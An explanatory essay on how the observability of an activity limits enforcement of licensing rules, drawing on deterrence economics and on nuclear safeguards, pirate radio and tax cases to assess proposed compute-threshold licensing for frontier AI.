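# Observability and the enforcement of entry limits: reactors, radio, banks, drugs and frontier AI

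## Why does an entry limit depend on seeing the activity?

An entry limit is a rule that only licence holders may carry out an activity. Governments apply entry limits to nuclear reactors, radio transmitters, banks and the makers of medicines. Some limits cap the number of licences, as with radio frequencies, while others allow a licence for any applicant who meets the conditions. Either way, operating without a licence is an offence even if no harm follows.

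Researchers and some AI companies have proposed the same kind of rule for the most capable AI systems, often citing the older regimes as precedents. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, describes one version, which would require a licence to use large amounts of computing power. It also reports the standard objections: less competition, more concentrated power, and regulators who end up serving the firms they license. Another difficulty is that an authority can enforce a licensing rule only against violators it can find, and outsiders notice some activities far more easily than others. Observability is how reliably, how soon and how cheaply an authority can learn that an activity is taking place and who is doing it.

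### What an AI licence would attach to

Developers train an AI model by having computers process very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the data well. The finished model is a file. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for instance to make it better at one task, and usually takes far less computing than the original training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a prediction of the next word in a sentence. A single answer takes very little computing, but popular services handle billions of requests, and by early 2024 inference already used most of the world's AI computing power.

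A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, which means thousands of specialised chips running for months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, of which two would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP and another would start monitoring at 10^22, a thousand times lower.

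AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The best-known is Nvidia's H100, and analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Regulators take an interest in chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can identify and count, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Few firms supply the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. An input with so few suppliers is called a chokepoint, and tracking it shows who could be carrying on the activity.

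### Finding the unlicensed and supervising the licensed

Supervision means checking that a known licence holder keeps to its conditions. The supervisor knows the holder's name and address and usually has a legal power to demand records, and the holder has something to lose by refusing. Unlicensed operators never applied, have signed nothing and have no known address, so finding them means searching a whole country, or the whole world if the rule is a treaty.

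A regulator's success at supervising licensed sites is no evidence that it can find unlicensed ones. It can inspect every licensed site every month, report full compliance, and know nothing about a building that was never on its list. Strict supervision can even make the search harder, because each new licence condition costs money and so increases what an operator saves by operating without a licence.

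Koopmanschap and Barten use this division to separate three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and detecting capacity that is already hidden. They argue that detection fails first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, so a lower threshold makes the job bigger and more expensive but doesn't change its nature. But a smaller hidden site leaves fewer traces. They also find that existing proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Their figures come from open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but the order in which the problems become unmanageable doesn't depend on the exact figures.

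Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar division of work, in which an authority first locates the computing hardware and then verifies that known hardware is not doing a forbidden training run. To locate hardware, they would rather track chips from the factory and look for any that go missing than search for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and several smaller sites can increasingly work together on one training run, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Tracking helps much less with chips that left the factory before it began.

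### How likely does detection have to be?

The usual starting point is an essay by the economist Gary Becker, *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker treated offending as a choice under uncertainty. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment expressed in money, and *Y* for the offender's income including the proceeds. The expected utility of offending is then

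p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For somebody indifferent to risk, utility is just money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, put the result in its simplest form: a person offends only if the gain *g* is larger than the expected fine. So a licensing rule deters an entrant when

p × f > g.

Suppose unlicensed operation would earn a company $100 million. If the chance of conviction is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter the company. If the chance is one in two, a fine over $200 million is enough.

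In the formula, *p* and *f* are interchangeable. Inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and fine them enormously. Polinsky and Shavell show that in this simple case the best fine takes everything the offender owns. If this worked without limit, an authority would need to observe almost none of the activity.

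A larger fine can't always make up for a low chance of detection, because nobody can pay more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies this to accident law. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since only the $100 million is at risk. In the deterrence condition, the offender's assets therefore replace the fine whenever the fine is larger. If a company has assets of $5 billion and would gain $2 billion from unlicensed entry, the probability of detection has to be above 0.4 to deter it, even if the fine on paper is raised to $50 billion.

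The calculation assumes that the authority cannot seize the gain. Polinsky and Shavell make this assumption for simplicity, and it suits their example of a hiker who eats food from somebody's cabin, but it suits business profits less well. If the authority can also take the $2 billion, the company stands to lose $7 billion in all, and the threshold falls to 2/7. For the same $2 billion gain, the figures are as follows.

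| Company's assets | Detection probability needed if the fine comes out of assets alone | If the authority can also seize the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| $5 billion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| $2.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| $1.5 billion | no probability is enough | 0.57 |

By this reasoning, rich companies are easy to deter, and the hard case is a small entrant that stands to gain a lot. A court can, at least in principle, recover money from a bank account, but if it seizes a copy of a trained model, it can't be sure there are no others. Prison sentences help somewhat, since people without money can still lose their freedom, but they only deter people within the state's reach.

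Shavell's problem is also one of the better arguments for having entry limits at all. Liability costs a company nothing until an accident happens. If the accident has a 1 per cent chance and the company owns $5 billion, its expected liability is at most $50 million, however terrible the accident. If the same company could lose everything it owns for operating without a licence, and the chance of detection is 40 per cent, its expected penalty is $2 billion, because the penalty applies whether or not an accident happens. That fortyfold difference depends entirely on detection, so if the authority finds only one unlicensed operator in a hundred, the licence deters no better than liability.

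Becker's *p* is the probability of conviction, which is lower than the probability of detection. If an authority has a 70 per cent chance of spotting an unlicensed operation, an 80 per cent chance of working out who runs it and a 70 per cent chance of proving the case, the probability of conviction is 0.39, just short of the figure required for the $5 billion company.

The threshold also depends on that company's owner's attitude to risk. It rises from 0.4 to 0.53 if the owner likes risk, with utility that increases as the square of wealth, and falls to 0.33 if the owner is cautious, with utility that increases as the square root. Becker thought the available evidence suggested that offenders like risk, since the chance of conviction seemed to affect them more than the size of the punishment. That evidence concerned felonies such as robbery and burglary, so it is a weak guide to companies.

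Polinsky and Shavell note that heavier penalties may also make juries less willing to convict and offenders more careful to avoid detection, in which case raising *f* lowers *p*.

### A cruder rule that people can see

The form of a rule also affects how easily anyone can spot a breach. Economists generally prefer to tax a harmful activity, so that those who value it most can pay and carry on, but governments very often ban or cap it instead. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) offers an explanation based on the cost of enforcement. Its running example is the American "blue laws" against selling liquor on Sundays. A Sunday tax would be fairer to people who badly want a drink, but shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch them. With a ban, an inspector only needs to drive past, and any passer-by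 can report a shop that is selling liquor.

Their model makes the trade-off exact. In an example with invented numbers, every firm in an industry causes harm of 6. Three in ten firms gain 10 from operating, and the rest gain 2. If all of them operate, society loses an average of 1.6 per firm (3 + 1.4 − 6). A tax of 6 drives out the low-value firms and leaves a surplus of 1.2 per original firm. A ban closes the industry and leaves zero. The tax is the best of the three options if it is enforced.

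Suppose an enforcer gains 2 from each proven violation and pays 1 to prove it in court. Detecting an unpaid tax costs another 3, while the model assumes that detecting a breach of the ban costs nothing. Pursuing an unpaid tax therefore costs 4 and brings in 2, so the enforcer doesn't do it, every firm operates untaxed, and society is back at −1.6. Pursuing a breach of the ban costs 1 and brings in 2, so the ban is enforced. The ban is a cruder rule than the tax, but it yields zero, which is better than −1.6.

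An entry limit is a crude rule of this kind. It checks whether an operator holds a licence, which is easier than judging whether it operates safely. Compute thresholds for AI are cruder still, because training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes. Glaeser and Shleifer give the strongest defence of such limits, which is that a bad measure outsiders can check may do more good than a good measure nobody can check.

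The defence depends on the assumption that detecting a breach costs nothing. If finding an unlicensed operator also costs 3, the ban is as unenforceable as the tax. Law-abiding firms still shut down or pay for their licences, and the others keep operating. Licensing is also harder for outsiders to police than a total ban. Anyone who sees a liquor shop open on a Sunday knows it is breaking a total ban, but if some shops hold Sunday licences, a passer-by also has to know which ones. A public register of licence holders solves much of this problem, but it doesn't help with holders who exceed the licensed amount, which, as Glaeser and Shleifer point out, neighbours and competitors can hardly ever detect.

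Bright-line rules also lead some people to rearrange their business so that it stays legal. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks got much the same result through swap contracts with Western firms.

### Physical and accounting visibility

Some activities are physically visible, meaning that their size, heat, power use or emissions reveal them without anyone's cooperation. Large data centres are among them, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, relies on satellite and aerial images to check what countries declare. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment is the main feature that separates a data centre from other buildings. A government can look for physical signs without asking permission, even over a hostile state, but the signs disappear as sites get smaller.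 The cooling plant is unusual for a building of that size at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but nothing outside is distinctive at 100.

Accounting visibility comes from the records and reports that the law requires of operators and their trading partners. Income tax gives an unusually clean measure of its effect. American employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and withhold tax from them, and taxpayers declare wages with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income with little or no reporting by others, such as some farm, rental and sole-proprietor income, the misreporting rate is about 55 per cent. The IRS likewise says that compliance is higher when a third party reports the income, and higher still when tax is withheld. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, by the Committee for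 a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington research group, notes that the agency itself calls this "visibility".

The tax figures also divide between the two enforcement tasks. Of a projected $696 billion in tax not paid voluntarily and on time for 2022, people who filed no return account for $63 billion and people who filed but understated what they owed account for $539 billion, so those outside the system are the smaller problem in money terms. One likely reason is that employers and banks report on people who never file, so the IRS often knows about them. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on audits, which miss some evasion, and Johnson has asked for better measurement of what they miss.

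Chip distribution records are AI's equivalent of the employer's report. The proposed treaty would give them to national authorities to compare with the clusters that owners declare. Unlike physical signs, such records can work at any size, but they depend on a trading partner who keeps honest books and is legally required to do so. If neither buyer nor seller reports the sale, only the physical signs are left. Records and physical signs are most useful together, because inspectors can then look into a large purchase with no matching building, or a building with no matching purchase.

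### Comparing activities

We can compare a reactor with a bank or a data centre by asking five questions, each relevant to some part of the deterrence condition.

Some activities can't succeed in secret, since a broadcaster needs listeners and a bank needs depositors. Others produce a by-product, such as heat, that reveals them. Every method of looking for an activity has a detection floor, the smallest facility or activity that it reliably finds. An entry limit that also covers anything smaller relies on voluntary compliance for those cases.

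An entry limit is harder to enforce when many innocent activities look like the restricted one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. A site a hundred times smaller uses as much electricity as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those. A detection method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent cases would produce ten false leads among 1,000 large data centres, which inspectors could follow up in a few weeks, but 10,000 among a million commercial customers.

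Paying for concealment reduces an offender's gain. If the company with $5 billion has to spend $500 million of its own money to stay hidden, its net gain falls to $1.5 billion and its seizable assets to $4.5 billion. The detection probability needed to deter it then drops from 0.4 to one in three. A detection method that is expensive to evade is therefore worth having even if it seldom catches anyone.

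Enforcement also depends on whether people other than the regulator can see the activity. Neighbours report building work that breaks zoning rules, and rival fishermen report illegal catches. Glaeser and Shleifer regard this private help as a large part of the case for simple rules. Polinsky and Shavell add that enforcement can be left to victims when they know who harmed them, but that the state has to act when they do not. If victims would learn of an activity only after a disaster, the useful witnesses are employees, suppliers and customers, and a small operation has few of them.

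The fine needed to deter an offender depends on how soon the authority finds the activity. Suppose the $2 billion gain accrues evenly over two years. If the authority reliably shuts the operation down after six months, the offender gains only $500 million, and a fine above that amount is enough to deter it. Late detection does much more harm when the gain arrives all at once. If inspectors stop a training run halfway, the developer has an unfinished model, but if they arrive the day after it ends, the developer has the finished model and possibly copies elsewhere.

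## How do regulators find an undeclared reactor or enrichment plant?

Power reactors are the easiest case for an entry limit because nobody can build or run one secretly. A reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that supplies 1,000 megawatts to the grid also releases about 2,000 megawatts of heat into a river, the sea or cooling towers. Construction takes thousands of workers and usually more than five years. The finished plant needs several hundred trained staff and about 20 tonnes a year of fresh fuel, which few companies make. It earns money only by selling electricity, and grid operators know every plant of that size because they must constantly match supply to demand.

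An unlicensed operator would need all these people to keep quiet for years, and no company is known to have run a power reactor without its government's knowledge. Nuclear regulators in functioning states therefore spend nearly all their time on supervision rather than searching. Even a government that withholds information struggles to keep a power reactor secret. In February 2021 Iran stopped sending early designs of new facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency still learned of Iran's planned power reactors from a government website and a vice-president's public remarks.

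The difficult cases are governments that build smaller plants to make material for weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise to place all their nuclear material under IAEA checks, known as safeguards. A state with an undeclared plant is like an unlicensed operator, except that the IAEA doesn't issue licences and its inspectors can't enter a country that refuses them.

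### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

Weapons makers need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel when uranium absorbs neutrons. Enrichment plants raise the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from the 0.7 per cent found in nature. The IAEA counts uranium at 20 per cent or above as highly enriched, and weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent.

Safeguards start when the state declares the design of each facility to the agency, including its layout and the amounts of material it will hold. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The operator then keeps accounts, adding deliveries to the opening stock, subtracting shipments and comparing the result with a physical count. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors test the figures by counting fuel assemblies, measuring samples and comparing the operator's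 records with the state's reports.

Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories that can identify microscopic particles of uranium. These environmental samples can reveal work that the operator never recorded.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts. The glossary's 2001 edition has the same figures and adds goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden loss. The goals below apply where the agency has not yet concluded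 that a state has no undeclared activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
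| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, an agency that exactly met the detection goal could still learn of a theft about three weeks after the thief had finished the parts.

Accounts are also only as good as the measurements behind them. Every measurement has some error, so the difference between books and count is seldom exactly zero. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The IAEA usually sets its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, at 5 per cent or less. At 5 per cent, inspectors investigate only when the missing amount exceeds 1.645σ, and their chance of noticing a real loss *L* is

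Φ(L/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The agency plans with detection probabilities of 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). To notice the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with 90 per cent probability, σ has to be 2.7 kg or less. If σ is 10 kg, the probability falls to 20 per cent. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, reaches that 10 kg with a measurement error of only 1 per cent if it handles a tonne of plutonium between two counts.

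Accounting therefore works very well at a power reactor, where the material sits in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, and less well at plants that process it as liquid or powder. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which set the detection target, are about eight times too large. If so, inspectors should be looking for the loss of 1 kg of plutonium, and σ would have to fall to about 0.3 kg.

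### What the accounts missed in Iraq and Syria

All this is supervision, and Iraq showed how little it helps in finding undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the IAEA and a special UN commission uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had missed it almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The programme had run for most of the 1980s, partly on the same site where inspectors came to check declared reactor fuel.

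One of Iraq's enrichment methods relied on huge electromagnets and used so much electricity that the United States had given it up for bomb uranium after the Second World War. Foreign intelligence services failed to recognise the main plant before the 1991 Gulf War, and a defector helped inspectors understand what they were looking for. Physical visibility is of little use if observers don't expect to find that activity at the site.

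In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including the parts that hold no nuclear material, and let inspectors into more places. According to the Congressional Research Service, 148 countries have signed the protocol and it is in force in 129.

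Where the protocol is in force and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The conclusion is only as reliable as the search behind it. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state with something to hide can stay out.

Syria had stayed out. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in the east of the country. The IAEA heard that it had been a reactor only in April 2008, seven months later, and inspectors got a single visit to the site that June. By then Syria had cleared and levelled the ground. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out how the agency pieced the evidence together:

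- The building's dimensions on satellite images from 2001 to 2007 matched those of a North Korean reactor with 25 megawatts of heat output.
- The pumps at the river could move enough water to cool such a reactor, and pipes connected them to the building. Syria said the building had to do with missiles, which would not have needed that much water.
- Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete a better radiation shield. Syria said it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration.
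- Samples from the site contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria blamed on the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, given the particles' shape and distribution.

Almost four years after the bombing, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In the same document, it conceded that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that it has to draw reasonable inferences.

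These signs were easier to interpret afterwards. Satellites had photographed the building for years and the barite purchases began in 2002, but the IAEA didn't connect the two until member states told it what the building was. Heat could not have revealed the reactor either, because the reactor had not started up. The agency complained that governments had withheld information and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

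The rest came out only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Samples taken that year at one of three related sites had already shown uranium particles, some of them consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into oxide (Shetty, 2025). On 17 July 2026 the new government declared nuclear material at a location it had recently identified (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Inspectors then found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and established that a plant in Syria had made the fuel. They also confirmed that the reactor had existed, nineteen years after its destruction (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

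By the agency's own measure, 73 tonnes is more than seven significant quantities. In 2008 and 2009, inspectors found stray uranium particles at a small research reactor that Syria had declared. They pursued the matter until Syria admitted to unreported work with tens of grams of a uranium compound, about a millionth of the amount they had missed elsewhere.

### Why centrifuges are harder to see than reactors

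The Syrian reactor was far smaller than a power station's. Running steadily, it would have released 25 megawatts of heat and could have made around 7 kg of plutonium a year, slightly less than one significant quantity. A state can get a similar result while leaving far fewer traces by using centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes in uranium gas.

Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade material takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern commercial plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, for a total of 250,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 30 kilowatts running continuously for a year. If older machines used five times as much, the plant would still draw only about 150 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the Syrian reactor's heat output.

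An enrichment plant also needs little floor space. Iran designed its main plant at Natanz to hold about 50,000 centrifuges, each taking up roughly a square metre. Its first model produces about one unit a year, so 5,000 of them could do the job in a hall smaller than a football pitch. Machines ten times as productive would fit on two tennis courts. Centrifuges run under vacuum, so very little uranium escapes for anyone to sample outside.

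Enrichment was once much easier to notice. American plants in the Cold War pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and used about fifty times as much electricity per unit of enrichment as modern plants. Better technology has since removed most of the physical signs of enrichment, which is as dangerous as before.

Thermal imagery is more likely to reveal a reactor than an enrichment plant. Some satellites carry infrared sensors that measure surface temperature, and analysts who follow North Korea's Yongbyon reactor have used the warm water it discharges as a sign that it is running. Such sensors have a fair chance of detecting a reactor that gives off 25 megawatts of heat, the same amount as a data centre drawing 25 megawatts of power. But an enrichment plant that gives off 150 kilowatts across a 5,000-square-metre hall emits only 30 watts per square metre, while midday sun delivers up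 to 1,000. On a thermal image, the hall would look much like any of a great many warehouses.

Foreign governments and exiles, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's two best-known enrichment plants. In August 2002, about two years after work began, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors first saw it in February 2003. Iran could argue that its silence had broken no rule, because the original reporting rule normally required a state to submit a new facility's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA's modified rule requires the first information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities under comprehensive safeguards that does not follow it.

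The plant at Fordow is much smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, two to three years after construction started. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site. American officials believed that Iran disclosed the plant because it knew the site was no longer secret.

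In both cases the plant was discovered before it enriched any uranium, though not by routine inspection. But both were large building projects, and nobody knows how many smaller sites have escaped notice. In 2010, for example, North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world. The North Koreans had installed them in an existing building, and the visitors were surprised to see them.

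### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran has since shown how quickly safeguards lose their value when inspectors are shut out. Israel began attacking its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60 per cent, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for a check on such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). When that story appeared in November, inspectors had not checked it for seventeen months.

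Since further American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, inspectors in Iran have visited only the Bushehr power station. It is the easiest site to watch from outside and runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. Iran says normal monitoring can't resume while it faces the threat of attack.

Satellite images have filled some of the gap. The IAEA used commercial images to identify damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and regular traffic at the mouth of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) identifies a new roof on one building there and a cleared path through the ruins of the building next to it. Inspectors can use such images to decide where to ask for access, and the IAEA did ask to enter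 the tunnels after seeing the traffic, but the images don't show what the vehicles carried. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose without going in.

Inspectors may be unable to locate even a declared enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new one at Isfahan, and the agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. Iran says it was attacked, but the agency can't confirm this. By contrast, a declaration naming only the district would be enough for anyone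 with satellite images to find a reactor.

The IAEA also cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran has, because its inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them. Counting centrifuges as they leave the workshop would be the natural alternative to searching for finished plants, but even if Iran readmitted inspectors, nobody could confidently reconstruct the more than five years of missing records.

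The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran has complained to the IAEA about the offer. Given how outsiders learned of Natanz and of Iraq's magnets, an informant may well be the most likely way to find the next site.

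## If every transmitter announces itself, why do pirate radio stations survive?

Secrecy undermines a radio station more than it does a reactor, a bank or a drug seller. An enrichment plant works just as well in secret, but a radio station is useless unless strangers can pick up its signal, and a regulator with a receiver can pick it up too. Yet pirate stations, which broadcast without a licence, have operated in American cities for decades, and some have carried on for years after the authorities identified them.

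In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues FM licences that fix each station's frequency, location, power and antenna height to keep stations from interfering with each other. The FCC also leaves gaps on the dial for this reason, and pirates usually broadcast in those gaps.

### Finding the transmitter

David Dombrowski, then the FCC's regional director for the north-east, explained on the FCC's podcast how agents find a transmitter. They drive an unmarked vehicle with about $200,000 worth of equipment, which shows the direction a signal is coming from. They draw that direction as a line on a map, then do the same from another place, and the transmitter is where the lines cross.

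Suppose that at the first stop the signal comes from the north-east. The agents drive 3 km east, and now it comes from about 27 degrees west of north. For every kilometre north, the first line runs one kilometre east and the second runs half a kilometre west. The stops are 3 km apart, so the lines meet *N* km to the north, where *N* + *N*/2 = 3. This gives *N* = 2, so the transmitter is 2 km north and 2 km east of the first stop.

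From about 3 kilometres away, a 2-degree error shifts the first bearing line by about 100 metres. From 200 metres away, the same error shifts the line by only 7 metres, so the agents drive closer and repeat the measurement until they have identified a building. Then they go up to the roof and look for the antenna.

Fixed receivers can also locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal arrives. With receivers at both stops and a third 3 km north of the first, the signal reaches the second and third at the same instant. The transmitter is therefore equally far from both, somewhere on the diagonal that runs north-east from the first. The signal reaches the first receiver 1.97 microseconds later, and radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the transmitter is 590 metres farther from that one. Only one point on the diagonal fits, again 2 km north and 2 km east of the first receiver.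 A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 30 metres.

Locating the transmitter doesn't identify the operator. The studio is often somewhere else, and Dombrowski said most people agents interview don't tell them the truth. Presenters are easy to identify because they advertise their phone numbers, but the station owner who rents them airtime may stay out of sight. The building's owner is easier to trace. In the case behind the FCC's *Notice of Illegal Pirate Radio Broadcasting* (2022), agents traced a signal to a house in Mount Vernon, New York, on 5 May 2022, looked up the owner in public records and wrote to her ten weeks later. The file number suggests the case had been open since 2017.

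### Complaints from people with something to lose

Agents usually learn where to start searching for a pirate station from complaints. Licensed broadcasters have the most reason to complain, because pirates take listeners and advertisers from them. *Statement of David L. Donovan* (2018), testimony to Congress on behalf of New York's broadcasters, describes how a pirate on the same or a neighbouring frequency drowns out a licensed station for anything from a few blocks to a few miles. A station that should reach 30 to 50 miles ends up with dozens of holes in its coverage. In one case, a pirate in New Jersey interfered so badly with the signal that supplied a New York station's emergency alerts that the station had to switch to another source.

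The Federal Aviation Administration also complains, more than a few times a month in New York according to Dombrowski, because faulty transmitters broadcast on the frequencies pilots use to talk to air traffic control.

These complainants do work that the FCC would otherwise have to pay for. The New York broadcasters hired engineers to count the pirate stations. Radio World, a trade magazine, reported that their 2016 survey found 76 unlicensed stations in four places in and around New York City, that the number in Brooklyn had risen 58 per cent in a year, and that the total might be above 100. The broadcasters were lobbying for heavier fines and had a motive to find many pirates. But anybody with a receiver could have repeated the count, whereas an outsider has no comparable way to check a rumour about a hidden centrifuge hall.

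People outside the FCC who pick up a pirate signal report it only if it bothers them. A pirate station on a clear frequency, far from an airport, may never draw a complaint. The FCC also uses complaints to decide which cities to search most intensively, so its own searches are likely to miss the same stations.

### What the PIRATE Act changed

Until 2020 the FCC mostly sent letters to pirate stations. Of 383 enforcement actions in 2017, about 96 per cent were site visits or written warnings, according to DIYmedia's *Paper Tiger Roars in 2017*. The law then capped fines for unlicensed operators at roughly $10,000 per violation and $75,000 in total. Donovan pointed out that a licensed station could pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for breaking a single rule.

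The Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement (PIRATE) Act of January 2020 raised the maximum fines to $100,000 per violation and $2 million in total, since adjusted for inflation to $122,661 and $2,453,218. It made landlords liable if they knowingly let a pirate broadcast from their property. It also required the FCC to sweep the five cities with the most pirates every year and to propose fines without first sending a warning letter. But according to the FCC's *PIRATE Act Report to Congress* (2022), carrying out the act would cost $11 million and Congress had provided no funding. The first sweeps began only in late 2022.

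The latest figures, in the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026), cover the year to September 2025. The FCC issued six final fines totaling $3.55 million and proposed ten more worth $750,000. One fine of $2.39 million, against a station in North Miami, accounts for two-thirds of the $3.55 million. The FCC also warned 28 landlords, down from 41 the year before and 45 the year before that. Three operators settled for a combined $26,000 and will owe another $969,000 if they break the terms, which bar them from pirate broadcasting.

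The annual report gives no total for money collected. Between January 2021 and December 2024 the FCC proposed about $14.5 million in fines and imposed $5.5 million, but Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* noted that the agency had not disclosed whether anyone had paid. A spokesperson told Radio World in 2023 that the FCC does not make such information public. Known settlements with operators are small. One Cape Cod operator, who said he could not afford a proposed $40,000 fine, settled for $7,200, according to ICQ Podcast's *Pirate Radio Broadcaster Agrees To $7,200 Payment* (2025).

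The three largest cases show how long a station can last after the FCC has found it.

| Station | History | Latest fine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Impacto 2, Queens | Operator never paid a $20,000 fine from 2015; US marshals seized the equipment in 2016 | About $2.3 million, October 2023 | Still on the air when Radio World last checked, in 2024 |
| La Mia Radio, Bronx | On the air since at least 2018; antenna apparently moved at least twice | Over $2.3 million, 2024 | News site reported a relaunch with a new studio, July 2024 |
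| Radio Touche Douce, North Miami | On the air since at least 2012; earlier fine and equipment seizures | $2.39 million, June 2025 | Operator asked the FCC to reconsider |

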